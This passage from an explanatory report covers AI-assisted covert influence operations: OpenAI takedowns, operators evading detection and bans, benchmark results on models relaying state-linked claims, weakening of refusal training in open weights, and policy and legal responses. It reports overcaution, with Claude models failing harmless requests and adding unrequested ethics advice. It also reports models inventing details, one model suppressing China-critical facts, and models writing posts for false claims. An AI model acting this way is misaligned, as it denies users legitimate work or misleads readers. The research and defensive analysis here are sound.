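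An operation that wants to send readers to a website has to post its address, however it tailors the message around it. In OpenAI's August 2026 case, some of the accounts promoting the supposed institute looked like everyday users, but they did little except post its articles.

Replies can also reveal a campaign. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), a Chinese operation that OpenAI called "Sneer Review" often generated both a post and the comments answering it. Some of its posts praised the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development and others condemned it. Claim matching would help little here, because the operation didn't stick to one claim, but a network of accounts that mainly reply to each other would still stand out.

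Coordination doesn't prove deception, however. Ten library volunteers who share every notice as soon as the newsletter arrives will post much of the same content at nearly the same time, but unlike the accounts in an influence operation, they don't hide their connection.

Operators know about these methods and try to avoid them. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes work reports in which operators, probably in China, planned backup accounts and kept each account's activity separate so that platforms wouldn't detect coordination. Accounts that never share a link or answer one another are hard to connect, but they can't make one another look popular.

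### How real operations used the text

Developers of language models can see what operators ask the models for, which social networks can't. Their reports are the best evidence on whether operations tailor text to groups in the way that PerDisNews and AI-TRAITS simulate. So far there is little sign that operations do this.

The August 2026 case began with an investigation into AI-generated social media posts, which led OpenAI to the website of the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" supposedly based in Israel. OpenAI concluded that the ChatGPT accounts promoting it very likely originated in Russia. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and mostly asked for comments in English, with instructions to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. This is minimal style imitation, since OpenAI's account mentions no attempt to sound like a particular group,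 such as pensioners, conservatives or members of a specific forum.

Mistakes in the operators' other writing exposed them. An article on the institute's website called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, but no German or English speaker would have used *svetofor*, the Russian word for "traffic light". A Telegram channel posing as an American outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". OpenAI's models had not generated the website's articles. A fluent model can remove such mistakes, but only from text that operators run through it.

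The institute has denied the accusations. The Jerusalem Post reports that the institute "strongly rejects" an article in Le Monde based on OpenAI's findings. But the Council on Foreign Relations found at least three of its own current or former experts on the institute's list of affiliates, and none of them had heard of the institute.

The data-centre campaign from June 2026 comes closer to tailoring. Its operators addressed two audiences, Americans and Chinese people living abroad, and posed as immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors in the United States. These personas resemble those of AI-TRAITS but describe the supposed writer rather than the reader. In the tactic that OpenAI singled out, the operators used them in messages meant for a single reader, a YouTuber, whom they encouraged to have a former Chinese police officer talk about America's failings.

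Much of the campaign's American material would also have passed a fact-check. The operators asked for comments and comic strips about electricity prices, based on a real regional newspaper's reporting, and posted them with links to legitimate news stories. But they falsely presented the posts as coming from ordinary Americans.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed two larger efforts, one of them a Russian operation in Latin America built around a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local employees wrote much of the centre's material, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to help make fake leaked documents, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*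 (2026) notes that they mainly used it to write progress reports for an unknown superior.

The other operation, which was Iranian, imitated trusted sources rather than its readers. It used seven invented Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

Older cases fit the same pattern. Operations that OpenAI exposed in 2024 posted in several languages, and one of them, Doppelganger, posted comments in five European languages, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Operators evidently adapt text to countries and languages. Finer tailoring may be rare because it isn't worth the effort, which would fit the small gains found in persuasion experiments. But these reports cover only operators who got caught, mostly while using one company's product, and an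 operation that used an open model to blend into a single forum would be the least likely to appear in them.

### How many people they reached

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which measures how far content spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. Category One operations stay on one platform and show no sign of spreading. Category Three operations appear on several platforms, with some sign that real audiences picked up the content.

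| Operation | Where it appeared | OpenAI's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute (August 2026) | X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack, Telegram | Lower end of Category Three |
| Data centres (June 2026) | X and other platforms | No meaningful breakout |
| "Tech and Tariffs" (June 2026) | X | Category One |
| Fake research centre (October 2026) | Latin America | Category Five |

The institute's posts typically got few views. Its associated Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but follower counts don't show how many people read a post or how many followers are real. OpenAI describes ChatGPT-written political posts on only one of these channels, the German-language "Lahme Ente"; for the others, an operator had mostly asked ChatGPT for logos and summaries. OpenAI observed little or no engagement with the "Tech and Tariffs" posts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT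 users' data had leaked.

The research centre's rating is the highest OpenAI has given to an operation it disrupted. The likely reason appears in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), which reports OpenAI's finding that campaigns which got false stories into established news outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This supports the sceptics' argument that delivery matters more than wording. Operators' own claims of success need more caution because they come from reports meant to impress their superiors, so OpenAI investigated the campaigns' impact separately.

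### What bans achieve

OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts in all four cases and, in the October cases, shared information with the authorities. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, but the Russian and Chinese operators had already got around that restriction by using VPNs, which hide a user's location.

A banned operator can also switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 was run by an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings in detail. Operators who run an open model on their own computers don't need an account that a company could ban.

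Banning a ChatGPT account also doesn't remove text already written with it or close a Telegram channel. The investigation that accompanies a ban is probably more useful than the ban itself. The institute's operators used ChatGPT only for a supporting task, but those posts led OpenAI to the website, its invented "sovereignty index" and the Telegram channels, which other companies and journalists could then examine.

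### What fact-checkers found in circulation

*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact with the University of Westminster, starts from content that people had seen, whereas threat reports start from suspicious accounts. It analyses 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026, which together had tens of millions of views in Britain.

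The researchers judged 94 of them (84%) substantively false or misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. They saw a real potential for specific harm, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health, in 46 (41%) and little or no such potential in the other 66. Most of these items therefore seemed unlikely to cause a specific harm by themselves, even though they had attracted attention. Full Fact argues that they still add to public distrust of information.

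Groups appear in this analysis mainly as possible victims. Ten of the potential outcomes would affect members of a particular community, such as through abuse of Jews, Muslims or trans people, while 39 would affect a large part of society or all of it. These counts don't measure who the content was aimed at, since a video that stirs up hostility towards one group may be meant for everybody else.

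The 112 cases are also a poor guide to how common tailored text is. They consist of videos, audio, images and false answers from chatbots, which can occur without anyone meaning to deceive. Full Fact doesn't present the cases as a representative sample, and *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), a second account of the analysis, counts their topics by fact-check. Such a collection favours content that spread widely enough for fact-checkers to notice, whereas a false notice written for one town's forum might never spread beyond it.

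## Refusals, labels and advertising rules

Several controls could stop or mark a tailored message before it reaches its readers. The model may refuse to write it, the provider may forbid the use, a law may require a label, and other laws limit how campaigns choose their audience. To compare these controls, suppose that a party in a council election promises to keep the library open late. Its press officer joins the town's forum as an invented pensioner, gives a model some posts by older members to imitate, and posts the result without paying anyone:

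> Library's open till nine Tues and Thurs now, and the large print's on the ground floor. I'm voting for the lot who'll keep it that way.

Everything it says about the library is true. The deception is about who is speaking.

### How models learn to refuse

Developers train models to refuse in much the same way as they train them to follow instructions. They collect harmful requests and similar harmless ones, then fine-tune the model on examples of refusing the harmful requests and helping with the rest. Then a grader, often another model, scores the model's answers against the developer's rules, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This training makes refusals more likely but doesn't guarantee them, so a model may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. Providers therefore add other checks. OpenAI, for example, combines trained refusals with classifiers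 that run alongside the model and with later searches for misuse.

Tailoring is hard to police at any of these stages. The press officer's request needn't mention the invented pensioner, so it can look just like one from the library, or from a health service that wants to adapt a vaccination notice for older readers. If an operator asks for 100 versions for 100 groups, each request may look harmless on its own, and only a system that compares requests could detect that they are connected.

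Training a model to be stricter can make it less useful to manipulators, but it can also get in the way of teachers and campaigners. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which describes a way of training models to refuse harmful political persuasion, acknowledges that the line between such persuasion and legitimate political information is a value judgement. Models can also refuse harmless requests merely because they mention a demographic group, according to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026). A library that wants a notice for one religious community might therefore have more trouble than one that wants a notice for everybody.

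Zugecova and colleagues and Leite and colleagues both found that models from 2024 refused requests for tailored false stories slightly less often than requests for untailored ones, though longer prompts may explain part of the difference. The choice of model made a much larger difference. In PerDisNews, Gemma 2 refused about two thirds of all requests and GPT-4o about 1%. In AI-TRAITS, models refused to write stories about religion, health and crime more often than stories about the economy, which suggests that they were reacting to sensitive subjects as much as to deception.

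### Refusals by models from 2026

In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. They left out claims that an automated fact-check had rated true. Another model then judged whether each answer kept the claim, made it worse, toned it down or dropped it, and its verdicts agreed with human ones 92% of the time. As a control, the researchers also asked for posts about 50 harmless facts, such as Paris hosting the 2024 Olympics.

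The table gives the percentage of answers that passed the claim on at full strength or worse.

| Model | State-linked claims | Harmless claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 70 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63 | 98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78 | 97 |
| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 |

The Claude models resisted most, but they also failed to write a straightforward post for nearly three in ten harmless claims. Haiku often added unrequested advice on journalism ethics, which the judge counted as toning the claim down.

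A model can also reduce harm without refusing. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but it toned the claim down in 35% of its answers and never made it worse. The three Ministral models made claims worse in more than 60% of their answers, for example by inventing details.

Some refusals have nothing to do with preventing harm. DeepSeek V4 Flash relayed 96% of the harmless claims but only 18% of a set of well-documented claims critical of China.

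These figures have some limits. The models had no web access, so they couldn't look up a claim that was new that week. All the requests were in English, and none was for a version tailored to a particular group. Claims that could not be verified also passed the fact-check, so some of the posts may not have been false.

Models rarely refuse to write something only because it is false. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) tested ten models by asking them to write posts supporting 540 false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times, Claude Opus 5 refused three times and the other eight models never refused. The study is about the Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share, so many of its claims may have been harmless. That could explain why Sonnet 5 looks much less cautious there than in InfoOps Bench.

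Developers' own tests tend to give better results. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of 600 election prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated conversations that followed the tactics of an influence operation step by step, the figures were 94% for Opus 4.7 and 90% for Sonnet 4.6.

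Tests can give conflicting results about whether a new model is an improvement. Anthropic found fewer failures in Opus 5 than in Opus 4.8 in long conversations about elections, whereas Quelle and colleagues found that Opus 5 repeated state-linked claims in 13% of answers and Opus 4.8 in about 3%. Both results may be right, since a model can get better at detecting a scheme that unfolds over a conversation while getting worse at refusing requests for a single post.

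### What public weights take away

Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation by themselves. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks without safeguards, but they would still have needed substantial human direction.

Anyone can download a model whose weights, the numbers learned in training, are public. The developer can't search logs of how a downloaded copy is used, close the user's account or withdraw the copy. Filters on the developer's servers don't apply to it either. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, used such a filter to block 55 of 200 China-critical requests before the model could answer them. The only safeguard left in a downloaded copy is its training to refuse some requests, and further training can weaken that.

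Some models with public weights may have few safeguards to remove. Unmodified versions of Gemma 4 and the Ministral models relayed most of the state-linked claims.

### What providers forbid

Of the three large American providers, only OpenAI has a rule specifically against tailoring campaign messages. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid political campaigning. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define this as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The restrictions cover messages adapted to one segment of voters, even if a person reviews them before they go out. A campaign may still use ChatGPT to draft a speech, brainstorm slogans or summarise polls.

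Anthropic's rules were stricter in June 2024, when they forbade users to promote any candidate, party or political position. Anthropic revisited that ban in August 2025, and for a time had a narrower rule against targeting voters on the basis of individual profiles. Its *Usage Policy* no longer has a specific rule against targeting voters, and concentrates on deception, including concealed sponsors and networks of outlets that pretend to be independent. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, dates this version to 12 November 2026.

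Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter and says nothing specific about campaigning.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording campaign messages for one group | Forbids at scale | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Posting as an invented person | Forbids fake comments and other astroturfing | Forbids | Forbids deceptive claims that only a human wrote the text |
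| Misleading people about elections | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids if the aim is to deceive |

The press officer is astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, so the post breaks OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. It probably breaks Google's too, because the invented pensioner implies a human author. As written, these policies cover the case better than most of the laws below.

A provider usually sees the request but not the forum account that posts the text. Even a request that states its purpose can get through. In an earlier test, the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to produce personalised campaign adverts in about five minutes, although OpenAI's rules already forbade them. Providers have since added more monitoring and issued bans over some of the campaigns they found, but there is no comparable recent test of whether they enforce the rule against tailoring.

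OpenAI has downgraded persuasion in the framework it uses to judge dangerous capabilities, and Fortune (2025) quotes several experts who criticised this. One of them, Courtney Radsch, argued that the change ignored the risk to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states.

### Labels on generated text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains two relevant labelling duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The first requires providers to mark generated text in a form that software can detect. The July 2026 amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The duty doesn't apply when a system only assists with standard editing, or doesn't substantially change the user's input or its meaning.

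That exception could matter a great deal for tailoring. If the press officer writes the post and asks a model only to put it in the forum's style, the meaning stays the same, and the provider could argue that no mark is needed. Regulators may well reject this argument when the model rewrites the whole post. Even then, a mark is hard to detect in a text of about 30 words.

The second duty requires organisations and professionals who use a model to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can easily meet that condition, but the party can hardly take editorial responsibility for a post while pretending that a pensioner wrote it. It could still argue that the duty doesn't apply because the post was meant to persuade,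 not to inform. The duty also wouldn't apply if a volunteer had posted it as a private individual.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, are broader and apply whether or not a post is political or paid for. They require ordinary users to declare AI-generated content when they post it, and platforms to label content they suspect is AI-generated. But they too depend largely on the honesty of the person posting, because copied and pasted text usually carries no hidden data for a platform to detect.

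Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, found that people judge campaign contact more harshly when they know an AI is involved, which gives a deceiver one more reason to leave off an AI label. Companies have so far put more public effort into marking images than text. The image provenance marks described in OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) do not cover text.

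### Rules on political adverts

EU Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers political advertising, whether or not it involves AI. An advert must carry a label that names the sponsor, identifies the election concerned and says whether the advert was targeted. Online targeting that uses personal data is legal only if the campaign collected the data from the people concerned and they explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions, is illegal even with consent.

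The regulation defines political advertising to include material that a party produces in-house, so the press officer's post may count. But the regulation's main duties don't apply to it. The labelling duties fall mostly on businesses that provide advertising services, and hosting a forum post for free isn't an advertising service. The targeting rules cover the use of personal data to select who sees a message, and the press officer only put the post on a forum where many pensioners will read it, in words that suit them.

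If the party had instead paid a social network to show the same words to users identified as over 70, both sets of rules would apply. The regulation therefore covers how a message is delivered but not how it is worded. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in the EU in the autumn of 2025, which closed a channel to honest campaigns but did not address disguised accounts.

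British law comes closer, because the Elections Act 2022 requires parties, candidates and registered campaigners to name the promoter of their digital campaign material even when nobody has paid to place it. In a British council election, the press officer's post would need the party's name on it, which would end the disguise. A foreign operator doesn't have to identify itself in unpaid posts, but could be committing foreign interference under the National Security Act 2023. That offence covers misrepresenting one's identity, even if the information is true, when someone acts for a foreign power and has an aim such as influencing how people take part in politics. Investigators would still have to find out who was posing as the pensioner.

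In the United States, OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill that would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. The bill would not cover the library post, because the post concerns a local election and makes no false claim about any candidate.

### Manipulation and systemic risk

The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI, in force since February 2025, might cover some tailored disinformation, but its conditions are narrow. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

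The library post clearly does not meet the harm condition. A false health story could, but a prosecutor would also have to show that the technique had distorted somebody's decision. The gain from tailoring is probably small, so the prosecutor would have to rely mostly on the falsehood. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or social or economic situation, but writing in a style that pensioners like falls well short of exploiting their age.

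The Digital Services Act puts duties on platforms instead of authors. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess at least once a year how their services could harm elections and public debate, including through fake accounts. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. In December 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over how it handled such risks around Romania's presidential election.

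This law applies without proof that a particular post is false, machine-written or paid for, so it suits disguised campaigns better than the others do. But it requires large platforms to manage risks in general, not to remove this one post. Meta has to consider fake accounts like the pensioner's if the town's forum is a Facebook group, but the duty doesn't apply if the council runs the forum on its own website.

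### The free-speech objection

Parties, charities and health services all adapt their messages to their audiences, so a rule against tailoring restricts legitimate speech. Rules against concealing one's identity can do the same, because some people have good reasons to stay anonymous. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for leaflets against a proposed school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on anonymous campaign literature and described anonymity as a protection against the tyranny of the majority.

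The usual reply is that the law can restrict deception about the speaker without restricting opinions. McIntyre withheld her name, but she didn't invent a person, and she did oppose the tax. The press officer invents a voter so that support for the party looks more independent than it is. A rule against inventing voters would still let the party publish the same words under its own name.

Enforcement is difficult because, from the outside, a real pensioner using a nickname looks the same as an invented one. A platform that demanded identity documents to tell them apart would take away the anonymity that McIntyre relied on. For unpaid posts, the British rule avoids this problem by putting the duty on parties, candidates and registered campaigners rather than private citizens. It catches fewer deceivers as a result, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for preserving anonymity.

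OpenAI's ban on segmented campaign messages is harder to defend on these grounds. To prevent a slight persuasive advantage, it stops an honest party from using ChatGPT to reword its library leaflet for pensioners, even if the party sends the leaflet out under its own name. OpenAI says its campaign limits give the public and governments more time to adapt. As a private company, it can also refuse uses that a government could not ban, and the party can still write the pensioners' version itself.

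## Warnings and corrections for readers

Some tailored messages will get past the refusals, detectors and rules, and their effect then depends partly on the reader. Other people can warn readers that a message is aimed at them, teach them in advance how manipulation works, or correct false claims afterwards. They may tailor these corrections with the same tools a propagandist would use.

### Spotting an advert aimed at you

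In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021), Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues showed women in Britain ten beauty adverts. Five had slogans for extraverts, such as "Love the spotlight", and five had quieter ones for introverts. The women had to say which adverts targeted people with their personality.

In the first experiment, with 284 women, one group took an eight-question extraversion test and saw how they compared with other people. They then classified 90% of the adverts correctly. A control group, which answered questions about technology instead, classified 64% correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

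A second experiment, with 544 women, tested parts of this training separately. Reading a description of extraversion made no clear difference to accuracy (72%, compared with 70% for an unrelated description). Taking the test without seeing the result raised accuracy to 83%, compared with 67% for women who answered the technology questions. Knowing which trait advertisers are using therefore seems to help only people who have also thought about their own level of that trait.

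The task in Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' experiments was much easier than spotting a targeted advert in a real feed. The women knew that the adverts targeted personality, and the training pointed them to the right trait. Someone who has just read that she is an extravert only has to recognise which slogans would suit extraverts. The experiments measured only detection, so they don't show whether an advert becomes less appealing once someone spots the targeting.

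### Warnings on targeted adverts

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested whether a warning removes the persuasive advantage of adverts matched to a reader's personality. They recruited people in the top or bottom 30% for openness to experience and showed each of them 15 political adverts that had run on Facebook in Britain. Five adverts didn't match the person's level of openness, five matched it, and another five matched it and came with a pop-up warning. In the later studies, the warning described the advert as apparently written "in a style tailored to appeal to you".

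The table gives the results in points on a five-point scale of persuasiveness.

| Study | People | Advantage of matching adverts | Reduction from the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

Matching adverts kept most of their advantage in every study. Only the last reduction was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.046).

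Carrella and colleagues call the warning's effect practically zero because it fell within 0.126 points of zero in all three studies. That range is too wide to support the claim, since a reduction of 0.12 points would fall inside it yet remove more than half of the advantage in any of the studies. In Study 2b, the estimated reduction was over a third of the advantage. The safer conclusion is that the warning did little but may have had some effect.

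Some participants may have read the warning as a recommendation, since it told them the advert suited them. They also knew the researchers had their personality test answers. Earlier research suggests that people object more when an advertiser has inferred such information or tracked them across websites, so a warning about covert profiling might work better.

This kind of warning appears when a message fits its reader closely, whether or not the message is true. After the first study, the researchers removed government health adverts because the pop-up could have cast doubt on sound advice. It could also appear on the library's leaflet for retired readers. To judge the fit, the software also needs information about the reader. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* proposes a browser extension that would gradually learn its users' personalities, so people would have to let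 the extension profile them to be protected from profiling by others.

### Telling people that an AI is involved

An AI label can change what people think of the sender, how far the message persuades them, or both. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured opinions of the sender in early 2026 among 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposite side that wanted to contact people, using either a human or an AI chatbot, to inform or to persuade them.

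The table shows how much each feature changed the average answer on seven-point scales.

| Judgement | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact is acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Poor opinion of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Threat to freedom of opinion | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
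| Would avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Willing to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |

Using an AI lowered goodwill towards the organisation by about half a point but made no significant difference to whether people would take part. The penalty was larger among people who already thought AI was risky. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no sign that people reacted especially strongly to an AI that openly tried to persuade, although they had expected this. In Britain, the AI penalty was smaller on some measures when the contact was openly persuasive.

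Nobody in the study read a campaign's arguments, so it did not measure persuasion. Experiments on persuasion, summarised by Noels and colleagues, had mixed results. Teigen and colleagues found that people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI instead of a human. Böhm and colleagues found that disclosure made the source of advice seem less competent, but people were just as willing to use or share the advice. Matz and colleagues found hardly any penalty from disclosure for adverts matched to personality.

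Distrusting AI in general may not protect people from a particular text. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A misleading article written by an AI influenced participants' reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. A message designed to lower trust in AI-generated information did so, but didn't significantly weaken the article's influence. A short disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the article's content afterwards worked better.

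A covert operation won't disclose its use of AI, so only campaigns that are honest about it lose goodwill. Labels might even make unlabelled posts more credible. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues similarly found that fact-check warnings on some false headlines made those without warnings seem more accurate.

### Prebunking

Prebunking explains a manipulative technique or a false claim before people meet it, usually with a weakened example and a rebuttal. If rumours about the library were likely, it might post this:

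> You may see posts saying we've gone back to closing at six. We haven't. The current hours are always on the front door.

Prebunking makes people slightly better at recognising manipulation. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos about manipulative techniques, shown as adverts on YouTube. Viewers asked within a day recognised the technique about 5 percentage points more often than people who hadn't seen a video. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit of texts and videos can last a month, while the benefit of games fades sooner.

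Prebunking can also change beliefs for a time. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) reports that, in an experiment with 4,293 registered American voters, prebunks written with a language model reduced belief in election rumours for at least a week. In earlier experiments by Maertens and colleagues, people who had played a game about misinformation rated misleading headlines as less reliable. The effect lasted at least three months when the researchers tested them regularly. Without the repeated tests, which probably served as reminders, it was no longer significant after two months.

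A drop in belief in false claims isn't always an improvement, because a reader who becomes suspicious of everything will also believe them less. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* therefore measures the average believability of true claims minus that of false ones. If a lesson lowers the believability of false claims from 4 to 3 and of true claims from 5 to 4, the gap is still 1, and readers have only become more distrustful. The study also tested 280 claims on readers simulated by a language model. This can show how one model responds to different instructions, but not how people would respond.

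Improving people's judgement may not change what they share. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reports null results from two preregistered field studies.

These lessons also don't address tailored disinformation like the press officer's post, which makes no false claim about the library and uses no obvious trick. A lesson could accurately warn people that some forum posts come from invented neighbours, but it would mostly make them suspicious of real neighbours.

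Some researchers want to tailor the prebunking itself. Barman and Conlan found that prebunking messages had less influence on right-leaning participants, and suggest that nudges, which are light prompts, might work better for such readers. But overall, nudges did no better than no intervention, so that suggestion needs testing. Barman, in *Using Personalisation to Tackle Misinformation and Disinformation on Social Media*, proposes a system that chooses the intervention from a user's profile. Macko cites Barman's work as showing that personalised prebunking is more effective. Differences between groups are a good reason to try personalised prebunking, but testing whether it is more effective requires comparing it with a good generic prebunk.

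### Corrections tailored to a reader

The best-known experiment on tailored corrections lacks that comparison for its main result. *MisinfoEval* (Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated social media feed of true and false headlines. People judged 52% to 56% of headlines correctly without help. They could then click for a verdict, which came with an explanation in most versions.

A verdict alone raised readers' accuracy to 79%. Adding a generic explanation by GPT-4 raised it to 94%, but adding only that an AI model had checked the claim raised it to 91%. Every version gave the correct verdict, so these figures mainly show how many people accepted it.

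The second phase of Gabriel and colleagues' study compared explanations that matched their readers better with ones that matched them worse, so it doesn't show that tailored explanations beat generic ones. GPT-4 wrote each explanation to appeal to readers of a given education, gender, race, age and political outlook. Among 157 participants, those whose explanations suited them were right 85.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the rest (p = 0.008). The paper describes the second group as "misaligned" in one place and "nonpersonalized" in another. "Misaligned" must be correct, because 105 participants saw explanations written for educated readers and the other 52 saw explanations written for uneducated readers.

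The researchers had people rate how helpful they found tailored and generic explanations on a four-point scale. Tailored explanations that matched at least two of the reader's attributes averaged 2.90, generic ones 2.71 and poorly matched ones 2.61. The system had to infer the attributes from survey answers, and only 49.5% of its explanations matched at least two. Overall, the tailored explanations averaged about 2.75, barely better than the generic ones.

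The explanations' content was a bigger problem. GPT-4 was given the right verdict, but 24% of its generic explanations used faulty reasoning to support it. Its wording also followed stereotypes. On a measure of formality, explanations for a white, uneducated, conservative man scored 78. Changing "uneducated" to "educated" raised the score to 96, and changing "white" to "Black" lowered it to 71.

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce factual errors by having their system look up information before writing a correction suited to the reader's demographics and personality. Their research group, ROC HCI, reports that the corrections averaged 3.99 out of 5 for persuasiveness. GPT-4o-mini gave those scores, so a test with people would still be needed to show whether the corrections persuade them.

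### Replies that fit a conversation

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful or abusive comment. It usually aims to make people more civil, whereas a correction aims to change a belief, but the same question about tailoring applies to both. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, 2024) reported that replies adapted to the context could be significantly more persuasive than generic ones. A larger follow-up shows that this depends heavily on the kind of adaptation.

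In the follow-up, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 13B answer 128 abusive comments from political forums on Reddit. About 4,800 people rated a selection of the replies on measures that included how likely each was to persuade the commenter to be more civil. Replies did better than generic ones when the model had seen the preceding conversation and ten of the commenter's earlier posts.

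However, the commenter's history may have added little. When raters could also see the context, only the replies based on the conversation alone were significantly more likely to be judged persuasive to the commenter. The replies that also used the history were a third longer than the generic ones (74 tokens against 56), and their length could explain some of their success.

An organisation that trains a model to write like a forum's regulars may also make it abusive like some of them. Training the model on Reddit comments to copy the forums' style made its replies seem more human to raters, but less persuasive. In one version, which was also given the conversation and the commenter's history, 91% of replies contained no recognisable attempt to moderate and 9% were themselves abusive. The researchers trace the abuse to the Reddit comments, 19% of which were toxic. The lack of moderation came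 more from a second training set of rebuttals that don't address the commenter.

All these ratings are onlookers' guesses about someone else. A field experiment by Bär and colleagues instead measured what people posted afterwards. Replies adapted to the hateful post increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting.

### Answering a believer's own reasons

A correction can also respond to the reasons people give, without knowing who they are. Suppose someone insists that the library still closes at six because they went at seven one Thursday in February and found it dark. A useful reply would be that the new hours began on 1 March, and knowing the person's age or taste in books would not improve it.

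Costello and colleagues tested this approach on people who believed a conspiracy theory. Noels and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo discussed each person's own evidence with them over three rounds, and that belief fell by about 21%. The reduction was still there weeks later. A person who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would end at about 63, so many participants presumably still thought their theory more likely true than false.

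The closest evidence on whether facts or manner make a message persuasive points to facts. In election conversations studied by Lin and colleagues, telling the model not to use facts or evidence cut its persuasive effect by more than half, although a model deprived of evidence may also argue worse in other ways. Manner could still help keep people listening. Zhou and colleagues found that readers thought AI-written rebuttals less accusatory and easier to follow than human ones, and linked this to the models' neutral tone, which is nearly the opposite of imitating a group's style.

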